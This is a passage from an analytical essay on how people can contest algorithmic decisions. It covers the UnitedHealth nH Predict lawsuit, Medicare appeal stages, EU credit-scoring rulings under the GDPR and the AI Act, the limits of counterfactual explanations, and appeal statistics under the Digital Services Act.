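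A rule that only doctors may deny care is a weak safeguard if the doctors barely look at the file. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes a separate lawsuit over different software at the insurer Cigna. The plaintiffs allege that doctors denied claims in batches, at about one a second. Potter, a critic of the industry, adds that Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a class action much like the one against UnitedHealth.

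### The lawsuit in 2026

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws behind them. The two remaining claims depend on the insurance contract. UnitedHealth promised in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, and the court will consider whether they did.

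The case will therefore not settle whether Lokken needed more therapy. Medicare's appeals process decides that question. It can restore one patient's coverage but cannot change how the insurer treats other patients. Australia's tribunal had the same limitation when it ruled on Robodebts.

In March 2026 a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the nH Predict software works and whether its developers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The judge also ordered UnitedHealth to disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make care recommendations. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the software's source code, rules or data. The plaintiffs may therefore learn how staff used the predictions but be unable to test the predictions' accuracy.

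The plaintiffs want part of their premiums back, arguing that they overpaid for plans that did not deliver the promised review. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) gives ordinary damages for breach of contract as the alternative. On 1 September 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence, which broadly holds that customers cannot sue over prices filed with a regulator. If the defence succeeds, it could defeat the claim for premiums.

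As of early September, the court had not certified the case as a class action. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a trial-ready date in December 2027, but Georgetown Law lists a new scheduling order dated 18 September. Three of the patients who were plaintiffs in April 2024 have since died, and their estates have taken over their claims.

### Five stages of appeal

UnitedHealth and the plaintiffs agree that there are five stages. For a patient whose nursing care is ending, Medicare's rules work roughly as follows:

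1. The insurer decides to stop paying. The patient must receive a notice at least two days before coverage ends.
2. The patient can appeal to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent reviewer under contract to Medicare. The deadline is noon on the day before coverage ends, and the reviewer normally decides by the end of the day after it receives the necessary records.
3. A patient who loses has 60 days to ask the same organisation to reconsider. It must answer within 14 days.
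4. The next appeal goes to an administrative law judge, and the patient again has 60 days to file it.
5. The last stage before the federal courts is the Medicare Appeals Council, with another 60 days to file.

If an insurer refuses care before it starts, the patient appeals to the insurer first. Since January 2026, insurers have had seven days, down from 14, to answer a standard request for approval.

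The second stage is the most valuable because it is fast. Lokken's care cost roughly $400 to $470 a day, so a patient who stays in care and wins at this stage risks a few days' fees, while one who has to continue to a judge may need to pay for months. Winning before the judge can get the money back, but a patient who went home will still have missed weeks of therapy. *Goldberg v. Kelly* addressed the same problem by requiring a hearing before welfare payments stopped.

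A patient who wins an appeal quickly may soon lose coverage again, as Tetzloff's wife found. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth requests new medical records as soon as a patient wins, so that it can restart the process. UnitedHealth denies this. Insurers have to be able to review a stay more than once, because patients recover. But after each new notice, the family has about a day to decide whether to appeal, while also caring for someone who is ill.

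### How many requests insurers deny, and how many denials they reverse

Insurers report how often they refuse prior authorisation, which means approval of care in advance. The newest figures, for 2024, come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by a health research organisation:

| Stage | Number in 2024 | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
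| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
| Appealed to the insurer | about 470,000 | 11.5% of denials |
| Reversed in full or in part | about 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |

The last two numbers are calculated from KFF's percentages. The share of requests denied rose from 6.4% in 2023, after falling from 7.4% in 2022. People now appeal a larger share of denials than in 2019, when they appealed 7.5%. Insurers have reversed more than 80% of appealed denials every year since then.

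Denial rates alone are misleading because insurers receive different numbers of requests per member. UnitedHealth had the highest denial rate of the large insurers, 12.8%, on about one request per member, while Elevance had the lowest, 4.2%, on about three. That works out to roughly 13 denials per 100 members at both companies, and at Humana too. Centene, with many requests and a high denial rate, had about 36 denials per 100 members and reversed 95.5% of those that members appealed.

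None of these figures shows nursing care separately, because the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has not collected the data by type of service. It is piloting that collection in 2026. The table also covers appeals to the insurer, whereas patients whose nursing care is ending appeal to an outside reviewer, who may reverse decisions at a different rate.

### The "90% error rate"

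The plaintiffs say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. They base this on an allegation later in the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* that appeals reverse more than 90% of denials. They make that allegation "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but do not claim to know it first-hand, and they cite no source.

Even if the figure is right, it is only the share of appealed denials that were reversed. It leaves out denials that patients did not appeal and predictions that never led to a denial, so it cannot measure how often the software is wrong. UnitedHealth Group adds in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that the figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market, not just the company's own plans.

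KFF's 80.7% reversal rate is much better documented, but it too covers only denials that were appealed. Those reversals amount to about 9% of all denials, and most of the other denials were never appealed.

KFF points out that some of the reversed denials may have occurred because the doctor's first request lacked documents needed to justify the treatment. In those cases, the insurer could have been right both to refuse the first request and to approve the treatment once the documents arrived, as with the new evidence in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. But the patient still had to wait for care they were entitled to. The insurer could have avoided many of these denials by asking for the missing documents first. This should be easier for nursing stays, since naviHealth's own coordinators collect the records from the facility.

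### Why few people appeal

The plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and Potter repeats the figure. But it comes from an older KFF study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. In Medicare Advantage, the share is more than fifty times higher, though nearly nine in ten denials still go unappealed.

Indifference is unlikely to explain why people give up after a denial, since about two-thirds of people on Medicare called delays and denials by insurers a major problem in KFF's polling. The plaintiffs blame illness, lack of money and not knowing how the process works, and allege that UnitedHealth counts on these obstacles. UnitedHealth denies the allegation, and neither side's assertion is evidence of why people give up.

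When coverage of a nursing stay is about to end, the patient gets a standard notice. According to UnitedHealth Group, the insurer provides a second document, the Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage, only if the patient appeals. Patients therefore have about a day to decide whether to appeal, without having seen the detailed reasons for the decision. CMS regulates both documents, so it could fix this by requiring insurers to send them together.

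Appeal rates also differ between insurers, from 1.6% of denials at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health. Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals. Still, a gap this wide suggests that the appeal rate depends partly on what an insurer denies and how it handles denials, not just on how ill or determined its members are.

### Federal rules and the WISeR trial

Insurers may use algorithms in coverage decisions, within limits. A 2023 federal rule bars Medicare Advantage plans from applying stricter coverage criteria than traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. In February 2024 guidance, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) said that an insurer may use software to predict the length of a stay but may not end care based on that prediction alone. The insurer must first reassess the patient's condition.

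The procedure UnitedHealth describes is consistent with this guidance, but patients cannot easily check whether staff follow it. An appeal may not reveal a breach either, because the reviewer can decide whether the patient still needs care without finding out how the insurer reached its decision.

From 2026, insurers must also publish their approval, denial and appeal rates. Some members of Congress want to penalise insurers when appeals overturn too many of their denials. An insurer could avoid the penalty by denying less care, but it could also reject more appeals, because it hears the first appeal itself. The penalty would therefore work better if it counted only reversals by outside reviewers.

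CMS has begun testing AI in traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorisation for far fewer services. The trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, started on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers selected services that CMS considers vulnerable to fraud or abuse, including skin substitutes for chronic wounds and implanted nerve stimulators, but not nursing stays. CMS has some reason to expect savings, because an earlier prior authorisation programme for non-emergency ambulance trips, which it later extended nationwide, saved about $650 million over four years.

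KFF's January 2026 report gives no results for the WISeR trial, and it may be hard to tell whether the AI causes more wrong refusals. In 2022, 28.7% of first-level appeals against prior authorisation denials in traditional Medicare succeeded, far below the rate in Medicare Advantage, although the services were different. CMS then changed how it reports appeals, so there is no comparable figure for 2023 or 2024 to judge the trial against.

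## European rights to an explanation, and whether explanations help overturn a decision

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract that would have cost €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit scores, had rated her a poor risk. When she asked how it had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, describes these facts in its judgment *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

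An American in her position could have disputed the entries in her credit report but would have had little chance of challenging the score itself. European law lets people challenge the score and ask for an explanation of it, though it is less clear that the explanation would help them win.

### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that change people's legal position or affect them to a similar degree. The article does not mention AI, so it also covers systems that follow fixed rules.

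The CJEU treats Article 22 as a ban in principle, which organisations must obey even if nobody objects. An organisation may automate a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

The word "solely" is a weak point. If a bank buys a score from a credit bureau and a bank employee then rejects the application, the bureau can argue that it made no decision, and the bank can argue that a human made it.

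### SCHUFA and when a score is a decision

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the German credit bureau SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

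SCHUFA, the credit bureau, argued that the lender had made the decision. If that was right, nobody could have given the applicant a proper explanation, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the decision and lenders generally do not know how the bureau calculates its scores. In December 2023 the CJEU (2023) solved this problem by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused nearly everyone whose score was too low.

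The ruling depends more on how lenders use the score in practice than on who signs the refusal letter. By the same reasoning, a European insurer whose doctors nearly always followed a program's estimate could not escape Article 22 just by having a doctor sign each denial. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege this kind of reliance on nH Predict.

An applicant may struggle to prove how heavily a bank relied on the score. A single refused customer cannot see how often the bank overrides it, and the CJEU did not say how much reliance is enough. The CJEU also left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorises this kind of scoring.

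### What the phone customer was entitled to know

The national data protection authority had already ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its assessment of the Austrian customer. The company sued to protect its trade secrets, but a federal court ruled against it in October 2019. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, declined to do so because it considered the company's existing explanation good enough, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling.

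She sued again, and a Vienna court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert said this included her personal data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check these, the expert said, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

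The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required so much. In February 2025 the CJEU answered that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must be able to understand which data the company used and how it used them. The company must explain even a complex system, but it cannot do so by sending her a formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The company also had to explain why the favourable score it sent her differed from the assessment behind the refusal.

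The judges' reason was that the right exists mainly to let people give their side and contest the decision. By that standard, any explanation that a customer can understand but cannot use to contest a refusal has failed.

The company may not withhold information just by calling it a trade secret. It must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access if it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that this was incompatible with the GDPR. As in the No Fly cases, someone else may read material that the person affected never sees. But disclosing a scoring method puts a company's profits at risk, whereas disclosing an intelligence file might endanger an informant, so a court should find it easier to order at least partial disclosure of the scoring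 method.

The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court, so the customer's case over a €10 phone contract still had to go back to Vienna after the ruling. More than five years had already passed since she won in the federal court, and few people would pursue a contract that small for so long.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a further right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system. People may ask for an explanation if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A guide for companies, *EU AI Act Article 86*, points out that the right applies even when a human was involved in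 the decision, which avoids the problem with "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR.

The right to an explanation covers systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act, except those that help run critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supplies. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the list includes AI used in employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. The essential services category includes credit scoring and decisions about public benefits.

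Article 86 is narrower than Article 22. It gives people a right to an explanation but not to a review. The Act's definition of AI is also meant to exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, so a European version of Robodebt would probably not be covered.

It is also uncertain how useful the right is at present. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that July, did not change this date. But it postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, which will apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. Systems in use before then are exempt from most of the Act unless their design later changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

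A lender could therefore tell a customer who invokes Article 86 today that no system is legally high-risk yet, or that its own system is exempt because it is already in use. The customer could reply that legislators chose to postpone particular sections of the Act, but not Article 86. That answers the first argument fairly well but not the second, because the exemption for existing systems covers the whole Act except its bans on certain practices.

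The 2026 regulation did not amend the GDPR, including Article 22. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes the regulation as part of a wider package that the European Commission published in November 2025. That package also proposed changes to the GDPR, so anyone relying on Article 22 should check whether its wording has changed since the CJEU applied it in these two cases.

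### Three decisions about one loan applicant

The CJEU assumed that people who understand a decision are better able to contest it. Freiesleben and colleagues examine this assumption mathematically. They start by separating three decisions that are easily confused. Suppose a bank wants to lend to people whose chance of repaying is above 80%, and a woman applies for a loan:

- **The decision the facts warrant.** The bank should accept her if she would in fact repay.
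- **The decision her features warrant.** The bank should accept her if more than 80% of people with her income, debts and other relevant characteristics repay.
- **The decision the bank actually makes.** It accepts her if its model, using the data in its file, puts her chance of repaying above 80%.

Let *y* be 1 if she would repay and 0 if she would not. Let *x* be her true features and *x̃* the features in the bank's file. Let *p* be the true probability of repayment for a given set of features, *p̂* the model's estimate of it, and *τ* the threshold, here 0.8. The facts warrant acceptance if *y* = 1, her features warrant it if *p*(*x*) > *τ*, and the bank accepts her if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*.

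Suppose the applicant would repay the loan and 85% of people with her features repay, but the model puts her chance at 76%, so the bank refuses her. The refusal is wrong on the facts, because she would have repaid. It is also wrong given her features, because an 85% chance is high enough to qualify. If only 70% of people with her features repaid, refusing her would be correct given her features, even though she would have repaid.

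Sometimes a person can prove the facts, as when a pupil accused of cheating has earlier drafts of the essay. A loan applicant has no such proof, so she usually has to argue about the information the system used to assess her.

Freiesleben and colleagues hold the bank to its own standard and do not ask whether 80% is a fair threshold. Most disputes of this kind never reach a court, and a bank is more likely to give way if the applicant can show that it broke its own rule. This approach does not help people who think the rule itself is unjust.

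### What a counterfactual explanation can prove

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in a person's data that would have changed the result, for example "with €5,000 more income you would have been accepted". It is easy to produce, does not require examining the model's internal workings, and can be understood by most people. It closely resembles the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested in the Austrian case.

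Suppose the applicant earns €40,000 and the bank tells her that it would have accepted her at €45,000. The model put her chance of repaying at 78%, and would have put it at 81% with the higher income. She objects that €5,000 is too small a difference to matter. The table shows three possibilities that all fit this explanation:

| True repayment rate at €40,000 | True repayment rate at €45,000 | Which decision is wrong |
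|---:|---:|---|
| 82% | 84% | Refusing her at €40,000 |
| 76% | 78% | Accepting someone at €45,000 |
| 79% | 81% | Neither |

In the top row she has a good case. In the middle row she is right that the bank should treat the two incomes alike, but it should refuse both, so the bank's error is that it would lend to somebody slightly richer. In the bottom row there is no error, because the threshold happens to fall between two similar people. The explanation is the same in all three cases. At most, it shows that the model makes a wrong decision somewhere near hers, and it shows that only if the two incomes do deserve the same answer.

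Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for two other popular methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME makes small changes to a person's data and fits a simple linear formula to the model's resulting estimates, to show which factors raise or lower them. It might show that asking for a larger loan would improve the applicant's chances. If a larger loan actually makes repayment less likely, and the formula fits the model well enough, then some of the model's estimates near her case must be wrong, though perhaps by too little to change any decision. Anchors looks for a few facts that are enough to determine the model's decision. It can reveal a wrong decision near the applicant's case, but cannot show that the wrong decision is hers.

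### When a counterfactual is enough

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, propose a lower standard, under which evidence justifies a review of the decision if it shows a serious possibility of error. A strange counterfactual might meet this standard even though it could not justify a reversal.

The less demanding test matters most where an organisation can refuse to review a complaint. Under Article 22, people can demand human intervention without proving anything first. Their difficulty is getting the decision overturned once someone has reviewed it, so the stricter test used by Freiesleben and colleagues is more relevant to them.

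Counterfactuals are most useful as evidence of discrimination. Huang and Grote imagine a rejected job applicant, Kenji, whom the employer's model would have accepted if he were white. He can use this against the employer even if the model predicted his performance accurately, because the employer is not allowed to consider race. The fact that another year of experience would also have got him the job doesn't weaken his case. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside, so Kenji's case doesn't contradict their proofs, but it shows that a counterfactual can sometimes do more than reveal a nearby error.

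Kenji still has to obtain the right counterfactual. The employer could tell him only about the extra year of experience, which is true and harmless to the employer. Testing one characteristic at a time can also miss discrimination. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Five such characteristics, each with one alternative, give 31 combinations to test. Many models also never receive a person's race but use data that correlate with it, such as postcodes, so changing the race alone would reveal nothing.

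Counterfactuals, which tell people what would have changed a decision, are a poor way to find wrong data. Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose mortgage application fails because the bank has her debts or income wrong. She would discover the error if the bank told her that it would have approved her with a debt-to-income ratio below a certain figure, because she could work out that hers was already below it. But the bank might just as easily mention a different change, so it would be simpler to show her the file.

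Huang and Grote's remedy is to let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with a case worker to help choose them. Kenji could then ask about race directly. The number has to be limited because somebody with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Huang and Grote concede that this would be expensive and leave open how much cost is tolerable. Counterfactuals were attractive mainly because they were cheap and people could use them without help, and this remedy loses much of that advantage.

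### Wrong data and overlooked evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should, by a bank's own standards, persuade it to reverse a loan refusal. The most convincing is proof that the data were wrong. Suppose the bank's file shows that a refused applicant owes €18,000, and its model put her chance of repaying at 72%. She proves that €15,000 of the debt belongs to somebody with the same name. With the correct figure of €3,000, the model gives 86%. The bank could now refuse her only by arguing that its model is unreliable, which would also undermine the original refusal.

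To make this argument, she has to see her file and have the bank run the model again with the correct figure. The CJEU confirmed in the Austrian case that the GDPR lets people check the data held about them. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the right to an explanation may also include trial runs of the model with other data. The 2025 judgment does not go that far, but it makes the similar suggestion of showing how different data would have changed the result.

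A refusal can also be wrong because the bank lacked a relevant fact. Suppose the applicant's file is accurate and 70% of people with the same recorded features repay. She has just signed a contract for a permanent, better-paid job, which the application form did not ask about. If 90% of otherwise similar people with such a contract repay, the bank should accept her. Tarhuni came off the No Fly List in much the same way, by giving officials an account of his trips to Libya that they did not have. Article 22's right to express one's point of view is well suited to presenting this kind of evidence.

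But nobody at the bank knows the 90% figure, because the bank's model has no input for the contract. An employee has to estimate how much the contract matters, and the applicant has to persuade them. Some mistaken refusals can't be corrected with any evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of an applicant who looks certain to default but will later win the lottery and repay.

They support this ground with a theorem that basing decisions on more evidence does not, on average, increase mistakes about the facts. The theorem assumes that the bank's estimates are as good as the evidence allows. Even then, it holds in general only if the bank lends to everyone who is more likely than not to repay. It can fail if the bank requires an 80% chance of repayment. For example, if 100 applicants look identical and 89 would repay, the bank lends to all of them and makes 11 mistakes. New evidence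 then divides them into 50 who would all repay and 50 of whom 39 (78%) would. The bank now refuses the second group and makes 39 mistakes by turning away people who would have repaid.

The bank may still be better off. An 80% threshold makes sense if a default costs four times as much as turning away a good customer, and under that assumption the bank's losses fall from 44 units to 39. So a bank that collects more data about everyone can reduce its own losses while wrongly refusing more people. This is less of a risk with appeals, because the people appealing have already been refused and can choose what to submit.

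### When equally good models disagree

The remaining ground applies only to machine learning. Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as which random numbers to start with. A bank could train 100 models on the same data by the same method and find them about equally accurate overall, but the models might still produce different decisions for a particular applicant. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

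Suppose 70 of the 100 models would refuse her and 30 would accept her. Only one answer is right for someone with her features. If she should be accepted, 70 models are wrong, and if she should be refused, 30 are wrong. Either way, a model chosen at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. In general, if a share *a* of the models would accept a person, the chance of error is at least the smaller of *a* and 1 − *a*.

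The disagreement shows that her loan depended partly on an arbitrary choice. It does not mean that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, because the 30% applies to a model chosen at random, before anyone knows its answer. If refusal is the right answer, all 70 models that refuse her are right, including the bank's. Even if all 100 models agreed, the bank could still be wrong, since models trained on the same misleading data can all make the same mistake.

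There is also the practical objection that models will often disagree about people close to the threshold. Suppose half of the models accept an applicant, and their estimates for her all lie between 78% and 82%. Every threshold produces borderline cases like hers. If the bank accepted everyone like her, it would in effect lower its threshold to about 78%, and the models would then split over people near the new threshold. The models were similarly split over many successful applicants, so a consistent rule would call their loans into question too, and nobody proposes to take those away.

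For the other applicant, the estimates range from 55% to 95% because the models have learned too little about people like her to give a reliable answer. The bank can address this by having an employee examine her case and ask for more evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues recognise both situations, but their measure of disagreement gives the two women the same result. A bank would also need to look at the spread of the estimates. Even a wide spread is a better reason for a careful review than for automatic reversal.

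The argument for reversing a decision is much stronger when the decision is an accusation. A bank has to set a cutoff for its applicants, but a benefits agency does not have to accuse anyone of fraud. If 30 of 100 equally good models would not flag a claimant, the agency can hardly justify a penalty based only on the score.

Disagreement is also easy to understate, because a bank that changed only the random starting numbers would probably find less of it than one that also tried different types of model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the comparison models to be drawn at random from all the plausible ones, without regard to the person concerned. Applicants could not check this themselves, so a regulator or an independent auditor would have to. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that the GDPR may already entitle people to know about such disagreement, because under its preamble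 organisations should use appropriate statistical methods and minimise errors. This reading of the law is bolder than their argument about access to data, and the CJEU did not consider it in either judgment.

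## Which notice, appeal and correction procedures are feasible

Evidence that a classification is wrong helps only if someone with the power to change the classification has to look at the evidence, and does so in time. The eight cases differ widely in this respect. The table shows how each procedure has worked for the people affected. The Michigan, Australian and Dutch rows describe those schemes while they were running, except in the columns on time and compensation. A dash means the case gives no clear answer.

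| Case | When notice comes | What it reveals | Who reviews | Who must prove what | How long it takes | Is the harm suspended? | Does the correction reach copies? | Who gets compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | After the traveller applies | The listing, the criterion and sometimes a summary | Screening Center, TSA Administrator, then judges | Traveller must rebut a suspicion | Often years | No | Not always promptly | No general scheme |
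| US credit reports | When a lender refuses | Entries in the report | Credit bureau, which asks the supplier | Bureau must verify the entry or delete it | 30 to 45 days by law | No | Recent recipients, on request | People who sue and show concrete harm |
| Michigan fraud findings | Vague questions first, accusation with the penalty | The accusation without the evidence | Agency, then a judge | Claimant had to disprove fraud | 18 months in one case | Not reliably | — | Refunds, then a class settlement |
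| Robodebt | Before the debt | Annual income, but not the averaging | Department, then a tribunal | Person had to disprove the debt | Up to five years for a refund | — | — | People who paid, and others who show a loss |
| Dutch childcare benefit | With the demand | The debt, but not the risk score | Tax authority, then courts | Parent had to prove full payment | Years | — | — | Every recognised victim |
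| Police face searches | At the arrest | The charge, but often not the search | Judge who sees only the police file | Police must justify the warrant | Two to five months in two cases | No | No, mugshots can stay online | People who win or settle a lawsuit |
| Medicare Advantage nursing care | Two days before payment stops | A standard notice, with details only after an appeal | Outside reviewer, then judges | Reviewer decides whether the patient still needs care | Days at first, then months | Only if the patient risks the bill | — | Patients who win recover their costs |
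| European credit scores | After a refusal, on request | The data used and how | Company staff, then a regulator or court | Applicant must show an error | More than five years in the Austrian case | No | Company must normally tell recipients | — |

Most of these cases are notorious, so they probably make redress look worse than it usually is. They are more useful for comparing features of the procedures.

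The two quickest procedures, for credit reports and nursing care, both have legal deadlines. A credit bureau that misses its deadline must delete the disputed entry, so it gains nothing by being slow, whereas travellers stay on the No Fly List for as long as DHS TRIP takes to review their cases. But a deadline can encourage careless work, as the half-minute TransUnion spent on each disputed entry suggests.

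The benefits agencies made people prove things, such as their past wages, that the agencies could have found out more easily. It makes more sense to put the burden of proof on whoever can get the evidence most easily, even if credit bureaus would then sometimes have to remove accurate entries.

Whether an institution can suspend a decision during an appeal depends on what it would lose by waiting. Suppose an agency demands $2,000 and takes 60 days to review the case. At 5% interest a year, waiting costs it about $16 even if the debt is genuine, though a few debtors may disappear in the meantime. Collecting immediately could leave an innocent person unable to pay the rent. Suspending debt collection is therefore feasible in nearly every case. Continuing a welfare payment costs more, because the agency may never recover the money, and letting a suspected terrorist fly could lead to deaths.

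### Passing a correction to everyone who holds the label

Only the two credit systems have general rules about copies. European data protection law goes further than the American statute by requiring a company that corrects or erases personal data to tell everyone it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

Telling recipients about a correction may not be enough to get the label changed everywhere. If an agency has shared a label with ten other bodies, and each has a 95% chance of acting on a correction, the chance that all ten will do so is only about 60%. If each has a 99% chance, that rises to about 90%. The agency can make full correction more likely by logging who received the label and asking each recipient to confirm the change.

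Another solution is to keep a central record that others check when they need it, so that a correction takes effect the next time they look. The cancelled gun alert in Maryland would have been less dangerous if the principal had forwarded a link to the alert's current status rather than an image. But a central record does not undo decisions already made. The State Department revoked Rahinah Ibrahim's visa after officials had taken her off the No Fly List, so a correction should also prompt recipients to reopen decisions based on the label. Nobody can reliably remove a mugshot from the internet, which is a good reason not to publish one before a conviction.

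### Two wider collections of cases

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, divides the obstacles to challenging an algorithmic decision into five types:

- **Opacity:** the person does not know why the decision went against them.
- **Explanation without evidence:** they know the reason but cannot check it.
- **Evidence without a forum:** they have evidence but nowhere to take it.
- **Forum without standards:** they can appeal, but the reviewers have no clear criteria.
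- **Standards without remedies:** they win, and nothing changes.

Most of the problems in the eight cases fit this scheme. Saad bin Khalid received an explanation without evidence, and the Austrian phone customer won in court in 2019 but got no new information. But the scheme leaves out harm that occurs while an appeal is pending, which is the main problem for nursing patients. It also covers only one person's challenge at a time, so it misses the problem in Robodebt, where people won their appeals and nothing changed for anyone else.

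Stewart also compares 168 legal cases from 19 countries between 2012 and 2025. Among the cases that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they got at least partial access to evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 where they got none. The four challengers who had received detailed explanations but no evidence all lost.

This striking contrast does not show that access causes success. Lawyers tend to take cases they can prove, and Stewart acknowledges that challengers with strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence. Stewart also coded every case alone and, in borderline cases, recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims and no access if their claims remained general. People with specific claims would probably win more often regardless of access. The paper also gives two different counts of ended cases without access, 11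 and 13. The results fit the mathematical argument that an explanation alone rarely proves a decision wrong, but they are weak evidence of how much access helps.

Pi and colleagues took their 43 disputes from an incident database, earlier academic collections and news reports. They included only disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable institution, and stopped adding cases when new ones showed no new patterns. This is a sensible way to identify the tactics institutions use, but it cannot show how common each tactic is. Complaints that people abandoned or settled quietly are mostly missing.

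Correction seems to be much faster when there is a good fallback. In 2020 the UK government withdrew an algorithm that had graded school leavers' exams within days of the public outcry, because it could use teachers' assessments instead. In Idaho, by contrast, people whose care budgets had fallen secured a replacement for the state's formula in 2017, but the state had still not fully introduced it by 2026. An order still has to be carried out after it is won, so the Detroit settlement lets the court enforce the new police rules for four years.

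### Whether institutions can afford to review so many decisions

Institutions often object that they make too many decisions to review every complaint properly. The best large-scale evidence on whether they can comes from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which lets users challenge an online platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or leave up content that someone reported. Users can complain to the platform, which must not rely on automation alone to decide the complaint, or go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator.

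Users appealed 165 million content moderation decisions to platforms, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* tallies the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms disclosed outcomes for 45.3 million complaints and reversed their decision at least partly in 39% of them.

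That is about 246,000 complaints a day. If a person spent five minutes on each, the platforms would together need about 3,800 full-time reviewers. Some of the world's richest companies can afford that, so volume alone does not excuse them from reviewing complaints. A small agency may have more trouble, but it also makes fewer decisions.

Reversal rates ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. Maynard calls the rate the closest thing to a "self-graded error rate". But as with Medicare denials, a reversal rate is not an error rate, because a shop may restore a product after the seller sends missing paperwork.

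Outside review is much rarer. Platforms reported 14,989 disputes before independent bodies in the same six months, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints. They lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision, probably more because evidence was missing than because their original decisions were wrong. The *Transparency Report* (2026) of Appeals Centre Europe, an Irish dispute body, covers more than 10,000 decisions made between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72% of them, the platform had not supplied the disputed content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. Users won 88% of all cases if those defaults count as wins, and 59% of the cases where the centre could see the content.

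The 59% includes many complaints about harmful posts that platforms had left up. The centre overturned 52% of the removals it could review and 35% of the account suspensions. The suspension figure is especially uncertain because platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible cases.

The centre's caseload has since grown quickly. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026, and says the centre overturned 74% of decisions where it could review the content. The increase in the overturn rate may partly come from a change in the kinds of cases. Scams became the most common subject of eligible disputes, and the centre had earlier overturned 80% of decisions to leave reported scams up. The centre asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content over the year and received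 two.

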